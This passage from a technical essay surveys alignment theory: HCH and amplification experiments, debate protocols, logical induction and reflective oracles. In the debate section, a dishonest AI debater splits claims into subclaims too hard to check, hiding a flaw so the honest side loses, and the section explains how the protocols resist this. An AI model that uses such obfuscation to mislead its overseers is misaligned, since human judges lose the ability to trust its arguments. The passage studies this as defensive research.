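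Ramanujan's answer gives all the solutions. Multiplying the equation by 8 and rearranging gives (2n+1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. This makes (2n+1)/(2x) a very close approximation to the square root of 2, and the continued fraction for that root generates all such approximations in order. The fraction 17/12 gives house 6 of 8, 99/70 gives house 35 of 49, and 577/408 gives house 204 of 288. The copies can follow this derivation and check it line by line, but making 451 separate checks does not suggest it to any of them. Zhu similarly claims that explicit verbal steps are good enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but that there is no evident reason why they should reproduce the intuition that found them.

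Zhu argued against the idea that HCH could know everything known to an AI theorem-prover that reasoned like Ramanujan, a requirement that matters mainly for trust. A commenter on the post guessed that HCH would have to work out how the prover functions and then reason in the same way. That might be possible, but the computation required could grow much faster than the computation needed to run the prover. A more modest suggestion was for HCH to flag any computation that it cannot understand within some fixed multiple of the computation's length.

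How much the objection matters depends on how HCH is used. HCH is meant to define what H would conclude, and H is not Ramanujan, so the definition isn't wrong for lacking Ramanujan's intuitions. The lack does matter if HCH is used to judge an AI that has such intuitions. Iterated amplification might partly escape this limit. Christiano and colleagues note that the trained assistant discards the division into subquestions and may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. But the more it relies on such shortcuts, the less the definition of HCH helps predict its behavior.

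### Do problems divide?

Critics of the approach draw on experience with companies and other large organizations, where dividing up a problem is often the hardest part. An engineer may find that a tunnel on the new transit line is too expensive. The best remedy could be to move a station, but only someone who knows both the geology and why the station is where it is will see that. If one copy of the official has spent an hour on tunnels and another an hour on stations, neither will think of it. More copies do not help unless somebody knows to ask the right question. Real teams that solve such problems tend to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps.

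Christiano and colleagues list three advantages that copies of an assistant would have over an office. The copies don't have to be efficient, because even a 10% improvement over a single copy gives the next round of training something to learn from. They can work one after another, which suits tasks that are hard to do in parallel. And they have no careers or conflicting interests to manage. The efficiency point is the strongest, but it applies to the training procedure, and only as long as dividing the work helps at all. The lack of conflicting interests is a weaker reply, because the trouble with the tunnel comes from missing knowledge and would remain even if everyone wanted the same thing.

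### Experiments with people

Christiano and colleagues had already shown that a machine can learn from problems that a program has divided into subproblems. Ought studied whether humans can divide problems themselves.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes an experiment in which 103 programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, from September to November 2018. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and some code, then handed over to a player who had not seen the problem. The players started 40 problems and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

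The result is weaker evidence against dividing the work than it looks, because the 48 hours of total work averaged only 72 minutes per problem, and a single person might also have failed to solve many of the problems in that time. Goldhaber and Evans also say that they made no rigorous comparison and that practised players might do better. The details of the failures are more informative. A chain of 41 players made good progress on one problem, but a one-line bug was still there at the end, probably because nobody could understand enough of the code in ten minutes to find it. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and needing the whole turn to read them. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

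Unlike a relay, which is a chain, HCH is a tree. Ought (2020) came closer to that structure with an experiment on reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then supported it with subclaims and supported each subclaim with quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

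Ought analysed 49 such trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, using 2,722 judgments. Without any argument, people did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the best settings accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, and classified 69% of all claims correctly. With one level the figure was 65%, and Ought could not tell whether the difference was real. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and others gave much worse results. A more natural-looking choice, the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates with a pass mark of 50%, classified 59% of claims correctly.

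Some of the weakness came from the judges, who disagreed widely about the same step. HCH uses copies of one person, so it would have less of that problem. The loss of context is more serious, because it would affect copies just as much. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The activists were called "rich kids" and "brats" in the supporting quotations, which makes them sound like teenagers. Anyone who read the full review would learn that they are in their twenties, but the clues were scattered and no short quotation could correct the false impression. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may spend a paragraph making a film sound good without saying so, and no single sentence from that paragraph will persuade a judge.

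Even when a problem divides cleanly, errors add up. The research group EleutherAI had the language model GPT-3 evaluate nested arithmetic expressions either directly or one step at a time. Working in steps gave 66% correct answers at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. The direct answers were right 15%, 4% and 2% of the time. The relative gain from working in steps was larger at two and three levels than at one, but at three levels about five in six of the stepwise answers were still wrong.

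The same arithmetic applies to the tree of 781 people. If each makes a mistake 1% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right about once in 2,600 attempts. If three copies do each step, the majority decides, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct final answer rises to about 79%, for three times the work. However, copies of the same person have the same blind spots, so their mistakes will often coincide. Zhu's FAQ says Christiano's scheme would need this kind of error reduction, which Christiano calls reliability amplification.

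### What a human judge can settle with help

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, helps clarify what such schemes could do in principle. Analyses usually simplify by replacing the person with a program that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. A weak HCH tree of reasonable depth can then solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, to find out whether a player can force a win in a board game, each copy asks one question per legal move, and the answers are passed back up the tree from the finished games.

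Debate, in which two AIs argue about an answer and a human decides who won, reaches the same class with far less human work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in 2018 that a limited judge can in principle settle any PSPACE problem if both debaters play perfectly. The debaters need to examine only the branch on which they disagree. In the tree with 781 people, that would be one question on each of five levels.

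Perfect play is a strong assumption, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest debater can then split an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for anyone to check. Both sides may know that the argument contains a flaw, but the honest debater can't find it and loses. In 2020, Beth Barnes reported experiments in which this happened. A 2024 protocol avoids the problem by giving up recursion, but it requires a debater to write out the complete argument in a form that a human could judge.

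In the 2025 protocol, Alice, the prover, divides the question into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden a flaw that neither of them can locate, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably show that any of them is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against a dishonest Alice.

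The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable, meaning that their conclusion changes when the probabilities of the subclaims shift slightly. Suppose a conclusion needs all of its 100 subclaims, every one of them is true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. The doubts add up to 100%, so Bob's figures are compatible with the conclusion being false, but each figure is too close to the truth for Alice to attack. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can find a stable argument. Many overlapping tests of a piece of software are a good candidate, since no single test has to be decisive.

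The theorem covers questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that one could check in limited time with access to human judgment. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in an early version's definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) then gave a simpler protocol for exactly the same class of stable problems. It also points out that the prover-estimator version's guarantees hold only on average over questions, and under a weaker notion of equilibrium between the debaters than earlier work used.

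Experiments on debate have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in these experiments that debate makes judgments more accurate on standard question sets. In the theorems, human judgment is a device that answers any question with a fixed yes or no in a single step. Ought's judges did not behave this way, and often disagreed about one quotation from a film review. Bob's probabilities do leave room for doubt, however. He succeeds if Alice, with her limited computing power, cannot find a probability of his worth betting against. Logical induction applies a very similar standard to a single reasoner's beliefs.

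## Logical induction as a theory of how beliefs should improve

A simulated person who thinks for longer may only grow more attached to a mistake, and a larger tree of copies may only add errors. Logical induction, by contrast, comes with proofs that later beliefs are better than earlier ones in certain respects. To make such proofs possible, it describes an abstract reasoner instead of a person and tests that reasoner's probabilities with bets.

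The use of bets goes back to the 1920s and 1930s, when Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability with an argument about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Someone who gives heads and tails a probability of one third each should be willing to sell $1 tickets on heads and on tails for about 33 cents each. A buyer of both pays about 67 cents and always collects $1. Probabilities that obey the laws never allow this, but nobody with limited time can obey every law. A bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner has missed, such as a digit of pi, can construct a Dutch book against them.

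Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but weaken the opponents. They consider only strategies that a computer can work out reasonably fast, and they fault the reasoner only if such a strategy can win unlimited amounts while risking a limited sum.

### Prices, theorems and traders

Every sentence φ in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75%. The sentences can be about anything the language can express, including a program's output and the reasoner's own prices next week.

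A deductive process settles the bets by slowly producing theorems. By day n it has produced a finite set Dₙ, and it never withdraws a theorem. The process could be a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In a simpler example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

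A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, such as buying four shares of one sentence and selling three of another. The amounts can depend on all prices so far, including that day's, but they must change continuously with those prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump from buying to selling. The program must produce day n's strategy in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

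The continuity rule exists because some sentences refer to their own price. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is 49 cents, χ is true and worth $1, but at 50 cents it is false and worth nothing. A trader that could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above would profit at every price. If its trades must vary continuously with the price, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

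Deciding whether a trader beats the market requires valuing shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted yet. The definition uses every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects the meaning of words like "and" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Each assignment gives a plausible value for the trader's combined cash and shares. A trader exploits the market if these plausible values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not bounded above.

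For example, suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has never risked more than 50t cents. Every purchase after that is guaranteed to gain 50 cents, so the trader's total profit grows without limit.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, given the deductive process. Any sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor. Traders may still make money, as long as their profits stay bounded.

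### A trader at work

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For each n, exactly one of these three sentences is true: "the output on input n is 0", "the output on input n is 1" and "the output on input n is 2".

Suppose on some day the prices are 50, 40 and 30 cents, which add up to $1.20. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.20. Whatever the output is, the trader will owe $1 on one share and nothing on the other two, and so keeps 20 cents. If the prices were 30, 30 and 20 cents, the trader would buy one share of each for 80 cents and later collect $1. The trader doesn't need any idea of what the program does in either case.

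The trader does have to be careful about timing. On the day of the sale, the deductive process may not have established that only one of the sentences can be true. As far as the theorems go, all three might be true, in which case the trader would owe $3 and have a net worth of −$1.80. Selling a new set every day could build up such possible debts without limit, and then the plausible values would not be bounded below. The trader therefore waits until the theorems settle one set before trading in the next mispriced one. Its possible loss then stays below $2, while each completed round adds 20 cents. (To keep its orders continuous, it can sell nothing when the prices add up to $1.10 and increase the amount gradually to a full share at $1.20.)

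A market that went on making 20-cent errors forever would let this trader win without limit, and a similar trader could exploit errors of any other fixed size. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose one can efficiently write down k sequences of sentences such that, for every n, the theory proves that exactly one of φₙ¹, …, φₙᵏ is true. Then

Pₙ(φₙ¹) + … + Pₙ(φₙᵏ) ≈ₙ 1,

where ≈ₙ means that the difference between the two sides tends to zero as n grows. The prices come to add up correctly on day n, even if running the program on input n would take far longer than n days.

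### Building a market that no trader can exploit

The market has to withstand infinitely many traders with a finite calculation each day. The algorithm begins by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial, with the polynomial as a time limit. If the program produces a valid strategy within the limit, the market uses it. Otherwise, that trader does nothing for the day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere in the list, but only the first n traders take part on day n.

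The next step limits the traders' losses. The construction makes a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's trades whenever they might lose more than its budget. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b) in a combined trader that the paper calls the trading firm. The firm can lose at most $2, the sum of all the budgets multiplied by their weights. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do so too. That copy's weighted profits would grow without limit while the other copies could lose at most $2, so the firm would also exploit the market. It is therefore enough to find prices that the firm cannot exploit.

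Suppose there is only one sentence and the firm consists of two equally weighted traders. At price p, one buys 0.7 − p shares and the other buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means a sale. Together they buy 1 − 2p. At 50 cents, the first buys a fifth of a share and the second sells a fifth, so the firm makes no net trade and cannot profit.

With many sentences, the algorithm uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy and lowers it by the number the firm would sell, keeping it between 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the traders are, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot make a profit. The algorithm then tries rational prices one after another until it finds some that let the firm gain no more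 than 2^(−n) dollars on day n. These gains add up to less than $1 over all days, so the firm does not exploit the market, and therefore no trader does.

Like HCH, each day's prices are approximately a fixed point, and there may be several. A bad solution could make the definition of HCH unusable, but the proof for logical induction works whichever prices the search finds first. The criterion still does not determine a single agent, because a different ordering of the traders gives different prices.

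### What follows from the criterion

The price of each sentence φ approaches a limit, P∞(φ). If the price instead kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

These limits obey the laws of probability. The probability of every theorem converges to 1 and that of every contradiction to 0. If φ implies ψ, the limiting probability of φ is at most that of ψ. The odd requirement from the first section, that a reasoner be as sure of a true claim about a distant digit of pi as of 1+1=2, therefore applies only in the limit, and on any particular day the market can give the claim 10%.

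Logical induction requires prices to be computable every day but coherent only in the limit. This also avoids a problem with perfectly coherent probabilities. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that it is hard to combine computable probabilities with a language rich enough for arithmetic. Several natural proposals produce probabilities that cannot be defined in arithmetic, and the most natural way of weakening these proposals still gives uncomputable probabilities.

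Assigning theorems the right probability in the limit is easy, since one could give every sentence probability 0 until a proof appears and 1 afterwards. A logical inductor does better by learning patterns before the proofs are found. If one can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ 1, however long the proofs are. The first theorem might take one day to prove, the second ten and the third a hundred, but for all large enough n, the price of the nth theorem is close to $1 by day n.

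Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims to start believing the later ones. This suggests an answer to the worry that a tree of ordinary people could not reproduce Ramanujan's intuition. If some fast procedure generated provable claims the way Ramanujan did, a logical inductor's prices would come to reflect the procedure's good record, and the inductor would not need to reproduce the intuition itself. But the prices would not explain why any of the claims were true, so they would be of little use to someone who wanted to understand the mathematics.

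Suppose no efficient method, even one with access to the market's prices, can pick out cases in which a certain kind of sentence is true more or less often than usual. The prices of such sentences then approach the overall frequency with which they are true. If distant digits of pi are unpredictable in this way, the claim that a given one is a 7 gets a probability of about 10% until a calculation settles it.

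### Expected values

A logically uncertain variable is a formula that provably picks out exactly one number, although finding the number may take a very long calculation. The output of a slow program on input 7 is an example. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the market's expected value on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)].

Suppose that on day 4 the prices for X being above 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The expected value is the average of these prices, 2.4/4, or 0.6. This average is always between 0 and 1, even if the market has not yet learned that X has only one value.

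The number produced by the simulated deliberation in Christiano's 2012 proposal would be such a variable if the program provably halts and the number is between 0 and 1. A logical inductor would then have an estimate of the number every day without running the program. This gives a more precise form to the hope that an AI could pursue a goal it cannot calculate, but no theorem guarantees that the estimate is accurate on a particular day.

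### Beliefs about later beliefs

Sentences can describe the market's own prices, so a logical inductor can estimate on day n what its beliefs will be on a later day f(n). The theorems allow any f with f(n) > n that can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). With f(n) = 2ⁿ, for example, the inductor on day 100 estimates its beliefs on day 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits.

The theorem called *no expected net update* says that for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ,

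Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ("P_f(n)(φₙ)").

A logical inductor's probability for a statement today is approximately the expected value of its later probability for that statement. If it assigns equal chances to a later probability of 0.9 and one of 0.3, today's should be about 0.6. A logical inductor that has learned how its expectations work does not keep predicting that it will raise its probabilities, because it would already have raised them.

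This alone does not imply much trust. The theorem would allow a reasoner to predict its later opinion correctly and still think that opinion foolish in the cases where it is high. The *self-trust* theorem rules this out, except in some paradoxical cases. It uses a variable 1(φ), which is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and a gradual threshold Ind_δ(x > y). The threshold is 0 when x is at most y, rises in a straight line as x goes from y to y + δ, and is 1 from there on. Let φₙ be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences and δₙ an efficiently computable sequence of positive rational numbers. Let pₙ be rational probabilities given by efficiently computable, continuous formulas in the market's prices up to day n. Then

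Eₙ("1(φₙ) · Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)") ≳ₙ pₙ · Eₙ("Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)"),

where ≳ₙ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right tends to zero.

Suppose a sentence has a probability of 0.3 today, and the market gives a 25% chance that its later probability will exceed 0.8. (This ignores the narrow band where the threshold is between 0 and 1.) The right side is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the market must give a probability of at least about 20% that the later probability exceeds 0.8 and the sentence is true. Dividing by 25% shows that, conditional on the later probability exceeding 0.8, the logical inductor gives the sentence at least about an 80% chance of being true, even though its unconditional probability today is only 0.3. The two theorems are consistent. If the later probability averages 0.9 in those cases and 0.1 in all others, the overall average is 0.25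 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is today's probability.

The gradual threshold handles paradoxical sentences. Let φ be the sentence "φ's probability on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If that probability turns out to be exactly 0.5, then φ is false, and a reasoner who learns this today should give φ a probability near 0. A theorem with a sharp cut-off that included 0.5 would wrongly require a probability of at least 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues' version lets the reasoner disagree with its later self when it learns that the later probability is exactly 0.5. If it learns only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ a probability of about 0.5.

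The theorem is also weak when high confidence is unlikely. If the chance of the later probability exceeding pₙ shrinks to zero as n grows, both sides of the inequality shrink to zero, so it holds regardless of what the reasoner would think if the later probability did exceed pₙ. The theorem is therefore least helpful for deciding whether to believe a very surprising verdict.

### Later days as amplified versions of earlier ones

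On day f(n), the market has more theorems, more traders and more time to calculate than on day n. Its prices are what the day-n reasoner would arrive at with more thought and no new evidence. One can therefore treat the day-f(n) reasoner as an amplified version of the day-n reasoner, and the self-trust theorem implies that the original defers to the amplified version on almost everything. Neither the 2012 deliberation nor HCH has a theorem like this.

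Self-trust alone would be worth little, since a fanatic also expects to be proved right. But the criterion that gives a logical inductor self-trust also limits persistent errors. Suppose someone tests the market's probabilities for bias on a sequence of sentences that the theory can prove or refute. They may select any infinite subset by an efficient method that depends continuously on the prices, then compare the average probability of the selected sentences with the proportion that are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the gap comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and that if it converges, it converges to zero. This limit on error is a logical inductor's main advantage over a simulated person with an obsession, whose mistakes may have no consequences inside the simulation.

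It is less clear what logical induction amplifies. The traders are all the efficient programs, in some order, and none of them has to resemble a human. A logical inductor can take in evidence about the world, since its basic sentences could be about the bits in a webcam image. Conditioning it on new axioms also produces a logical inductor. Given everything a transit official has observed, it would therefore provide a careful reasoner's view of that evidence. But it would not use the official's own judgment about which risks are acceptable unless someone found a way to represent that judgment.

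### No useful deadline

All of these guarantees are about the limit as n goes to infinity. For any margin of error, the prices for a given pattern eventually stay within it, but the theorems do not give the day when this begins. Prices that satisfy the criterion would also still satisfy it if someone replaced those on any finite number of days with arbitrary ones.

No improvement to the algorithm can remove the problem entirely. Suppose a computable rule took any sentence φ and margin ε and returned a day by which, if φ is provable, its price has risen above 1 − ε for good. One could then decide whether φ is provable by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a margin ε and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price is still 1 − ε or lower. If φ is unprovable, its price has a limit below 1, so the second search must succeed. One search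 would therefore always finish, but logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability for every sentence in a theory this strong, so no single rule can work for all sentences. Useful deadlines may still exist for some restricted class of questions, though the paper provides none.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the same gap among the open problems in understanding reasoners with limited resources. Logical induction gives no upper limit on what such a reasoner can do, and no practical estimate of how much computation it needs for a task. The construction is extremely slow because each day it runs a growing list of traders and then searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal, not a practical algorithm. They suggest testing whether a small market of fast traders, with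 approximate prices, would learn logical patterns well in a limited domain.

A different approach measures how exploitable a set of beliefs is right now. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) does this for language models. It takes a finite set of propositions whose logical relations are known and obtains a probability for each from how likely the model is to answer "yes". The measure is the largest guaranteed profit from any portfolio of at most one share in total. At the earlier prices of 50, 40 and 30 cents, the best portfolio sells a third of a share of each sentence, for a guaranteed profit of about 6.7 cents. The paper also defines versions of the measure with restricted classes of traders, and counts a model as faulty if it gives the same proposition different probabilities in different wordings or languages.

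Such a measurement needs only black-box access, so in principle one could apply it to a person. But it detects only inconsistency, so someone whose false beliefs all agreed with each other would get a perfect score. The score also does not indicate how anyone's beliefs should change with further thought.

### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor also cannot concentrate on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture or the transit system, because the algorithm has no mechanism for choosing what to work on. HCH is better in this respect, since every copy in the tree works on some part of the original question.

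*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to choices. Its agent faces a series of decisions. In each one, it picks an option, estimates the reward in advance, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses take the place of traders, and each one recommends an option and promises a certain reward.

The theory has two requirements. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent may go on rejecting that hypothesis only if the agent keeps testing its recommendations and the rewards fall short of the predictions by an ever-growing total.

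Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a known sum x and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of pi is a 1, and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly x. Because the known sum always pays what was promised, the agent cannot keep rejecting this hypothesis, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than ½. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays more than that on average, so the estimates must also approach or exceed ½. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x and ½ on average, which it can do only by almost always taking the bet when x is below ½ and the known sum when x is above ½.

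The agent learns to choose well without knowing the digits, much as a logical inductor learns to give them suitable probabilities. The guarantee again holds only in the limit. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, no theory can specify how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. By design, their agent also learns to maximize only the reward for the present decision, ignoring the effects on later ones. The larger difficulty for an amplified human is that the theory assumes an outside source provides a number for how well each choice turned out. For the transit official, that number is part of what the amplification was supposed to find.

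The basic theory has changed little in ten years. A survey by Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents the 2016 criterion as one answer to how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Levine applies it to a program that can read another program's source code and must judge, before any proof is available, whether the other program will cooperate. A copy of a person in HCH faces a similar problem when deciding which questions to ask, because it must guess which ones the other copies can answer.

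## Joining self-consultation to logical induction

A logical inductor learns, unlike HCH, but it does not start from a particular person as HCH does. Both depend on a fixed point. In HCH, the copies' answers have to match what the person would say after reading them. In logical induction, each day's prices have to balance the traders' orders. Demski's essay uses this resemblance to describe both in one framework, built on an imaginary device called a reflective oracle.

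### An oracle for programs that consult it

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a device that answers a certain type of question in a single step, however hard the question is. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program M returns 1 with probability greater than a threshold p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

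This permission to randomize prevents contradictions. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 more than half the time, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability q, so that the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were below ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making 1 − q equal to 1. Only q = ½ is consistent, because the program then returns 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to randomize at that threshold.

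Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows the rule for every program at once. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is used to find the prices in logical induction, and their proof uses a generalization of it. A device that could only tell whether ordinary programs halt would not be enough, because it could not in general predict programs that consult it.

The definition allows more than one oracle. If the program instead returns whatever the oracle answers, an oracle that always answers yes is correct, because the program then always returns 1. An oracle that always answers no is also correct, and so is one that flips a coin. This is the simplest form of the problem with the copies who believe in God because the other copies do. The problem also arises in games. Programs that use a reflective oracle to play a game play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that gives no player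 a reason to change alone, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. Two drivers who need to choose the same side of the road could therefore have an oracle that puts both on the left or one that puts both on the right.

A version of HCH built on a reflective oracle thus does not define a single agent until someone chooses the oracle. The rule lets an oracle answer questions about programs that never halt almost arbitrarily. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. A badly chosen oracle could therefore carry information unrelated to the person. The paper also shows that better-behaved oracles exist, for which a computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers,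 although nobody can tell when a guess has settled.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share one oracle. They think the assumption makes more sense for an agent predicting itself and, more speculatively, for parts of a single mind. Copies of one person, as in HCH, are about as close to being parts of a single mind as any group of people could be.

### Limiting the oracle

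An unlimited reflective oracle is much too powerful to model HCH, a tree of people who each have an hour. Let n again be the number of primes less than 2^(2^100). A program could count these primes and return 1 if n is odd. It would take an extremely long time but would eventually finish, so asking the oracle a single question with the threshold ½ would reveal whether n is odd. Someone with this oracle would never be uncertain about the result of any calculation that finishes, which is why Demski regards access to it as amounting to logical omniscience.

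*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why the oracle would still be omniscient if every question came with a number k and the oracle had to answer correctly only about programs that finish within a time polynomial in k. Take a program that receives k and runs some slow calculation for k steps. If the calculation has not finished, the program queries the oracle for what the same program would return given 2ᵏ. Writing down 2ᵏ takes only about k binary digits, so every program in the chain stays within its time limit. But if the first program can run 10 steps of the calculation, the second can run 1,024, and the third can run 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. The chain eventually reaches the end of any calculation that halts, so the oracle must still be able to give the result of every such calculation.

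The solution is a single limit, f, for the whole chain. Every program must finish within f steps, ask questions no longer than f, and consult only programs that obey the same limit. The oracle may give any answer about a program that breaks the limit. Only finitely many questions have length f or less, so the oracle's answers fit in a finite table that an ordinary computer could, in principle, work out.

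A reader of *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* said that its existence proof did not seem rigorous, but expected it to work. An earlier result by Fallenstein and colleagues gives some support for this. They show how to turn certain finite sets of questions into a game and find the oracle's answers from one of its Nash equilibria.

A bounded oracle still allows very long calculations. One program can carry out a few steps, write the intermediate state into its question, and leave the rest to the next program. Because the chain of programs can be extremely long, the amount of state that fits in a question limits the calculation, but each program's running time does not. This agrees with the earlier result that a tree of people can solve any problem that needs only a reasonable amount of memory. The post does not establish an upper limit on what a bounded oracle can do.

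### Translating between people and programs

Demski matches the two limits on his bounded oracle with features of HCH. The limit on running time corresponds to the person's hour, and the limit on the size of the call tree corresponds to the budget of questions in some versions of HCH. In the tree of 781 people, the person at the top has 780 calls to distribute. Each of the five people who receive a question uses one call by answering and has 155 left to pass on. The budgets on the next levels are 30, 5 and 0.

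The connection is older than Demski's essay. *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015) lists an idea of Christiano's, written up by Nisan Stiennon, in which a person uses a reflective oracle to ask themselves questions recursively and get immediate answers.

One can express HCH as an oracle computation by writing a program that simulates the person and lets the simulated person question further runs of the same program. The oracle only compares probabilities with thresholds, so the program has to convert the oracle's replies into a copy's answers. Suppose a copy would say "yes" to some question 70% of the time. The program picks a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and queries the oracle on whether the probability of a "yes" is above it. The threshold is below 0.7 in 70% of cases, so the simulated person gets a "yes" 70% of the time. For longer answers, the program can build the text one bit at a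 time, conditioning each question on the bits so far.

In the other direction, a person can carry out an oracle program by hand. Whenever the program consults the oracle about a second program, the person asks a copy to run the second program and report the result. This translation is less exact because a copy who runs a randomized program sees only one outcome, while the oracle's answer depends on the program's exact probability. The person could ask the same question 100 times and count the replies, but would often misjudge a probability close to the threshold.

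The second translation also assumes that the person can execute any program without mistakes. If they do, the answer no longer depends on who they are. Using pointers to make a tree carry out any computation has the same drawback. The correspondence is good evidence that HCH and bounded oracles have similar computing power, but an arbitrary bounded-oracle program need not be an amplified version of anybody. Demski presents the correspondence as a simple model that combines several colleagues' ideas, not as a theorem.

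### A market that consults itself

Alex Appel, a researcher who posts as Diffractor, used a bounded reflective oracle to rebuild logical induction. In Appel's version, called bounded oracle induction, a possible world is a string of bits. Each bit could record whether a certain sentence is true, and the deductive process gradually rules strings out. The market does not post prices. On each day, it produces a random string, and the probability it gives a claim is the chance that this string makes the claim true. The market produces the string as follows:

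1. With a small probability, which is 1/16 on day 1 and halves every day, return a string of coin flips. This keeps every string's probability above zero.
2. Otherwise, draw a program at random by flipping a coin for each bit of its code. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the draw favours short programs.
3. Draw a budget for the program, which is $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼, and so on.
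4. Ask the oracle whether one more losing day could take the program's losses past its budget in some world that the deductive process has not ruled out. If so, ignore the program.
5. Otherwise, run the program and read its output as a constraint on the string, such as "bit 3 is 1 or bit 8 is 0". The program may ask the oracle about the market's probabilities, including today's. If it runs out of time, asks a forbidden question or names an impossible constraint, ignore it.
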